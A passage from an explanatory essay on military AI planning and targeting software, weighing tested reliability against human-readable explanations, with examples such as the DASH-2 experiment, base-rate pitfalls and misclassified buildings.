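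A force that relies on tested reliability instead of explanations cannot cut back on testing, but it is doubtful that the Pentagon has enough staff to do all this. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its operational testing office to be cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth said in a memo that the changes would make the forces more efficient and save $300 million a year. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the staff reductions limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

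### A plan with no precedent

Test results are least helpful for a one-off plan. In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans had subtle errors that would have made them fail, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the general who described the experiment expected later versions to make fewer mistakes.

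Testers could count errors of this kind, but they could not measure how often the plans would have defeated a real enemy. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Matching a sensor to the weather is a puzzle, while predicting an enemy commander's response is closer to a mystery.

Even a long record of real operations may not show how reliable the next plan is. Suppose software has planned 200 raids, of which 190 succeeded. Only six of the 200 were river crossings at night, and three of those succeeded. For another night crossing, the commander could cite the 95 per cent success rate for all raids or the 50 per cent rate for night crossings. The smaller group is more relevant but contains very few cases, and for a new kind of operation there would be none.

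A commander needs to see a plan's assumptions and reasons. If the screen shows "Sensor: optical" and "Forecast: fog", a weather officer can spot the problem even if the software's account of how it chose the plan is inaccurate. The Pentagon manual does not yet offer a test procedure for plans written by language models. It excludes generative AI until methods for testing it mature.

### One building and the average

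Even an accurate failure rate does not show whether a particular recommendation is right. A low overall rate can hide a much higher one for a small group, as with the journalists in Pakistan. If software misclassifies 100 of 10,000 buildings, 60 of those errors could be among 100 former barracks that now house schools or clinics. A separate test of such buildings would reveal the 60 per cent error rate, but not whether the software had misclassified the particular building under consideration.

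An accurate explanation may show that the software labelled a building a barracks because of an old database entry, which a planner can then check. The planner would still need test results to know how often the software makes such mistakes.

### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of tested reliability can point out that civilians are safer with software that gives no explanations but is wrong once in 1,000 cases than with software that always gives reasonable-sounding explanations but is wrong once in 50. Explanations take time to read and can persuade people to accept bad advice, so the effort may be better spent on testing and training.

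Defenders of explanation can reply that no test covers every condition, and that an enemy will deliberately create conditions the testers did not foresee. The person who approves a strike may be the last one able to notice that a case differs from those tested. They can notice this only if they see what the recommendation is based on.

Wood wants explanations for engineers, and people who want explanations for users also want reliable software. The two sides disagree mainly about the job of the person who approves a recommendation. If that job is to confirm that the software is operating within its tested limits, familiarity and test results may be enough. If it is also to judge whether this particular recommendation is right, the person needs to see the data and assumptions behind it. Someone doing only the first job would probably not have stopped the strike on the school in Minab, because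 a fixed building in the military's own records would have looked like a routine case.

Experiments could show which approach leads to fewer mistakes, but some people would want an explanation even if it made no difference to the error rate. Kovite quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from a company over its military work and wrote that when people ask why an autonomous weapon killed someone, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". A failure rate below 1 per cent would show a victim's family that such mistakes are rare, but it would not explain why this one happened.
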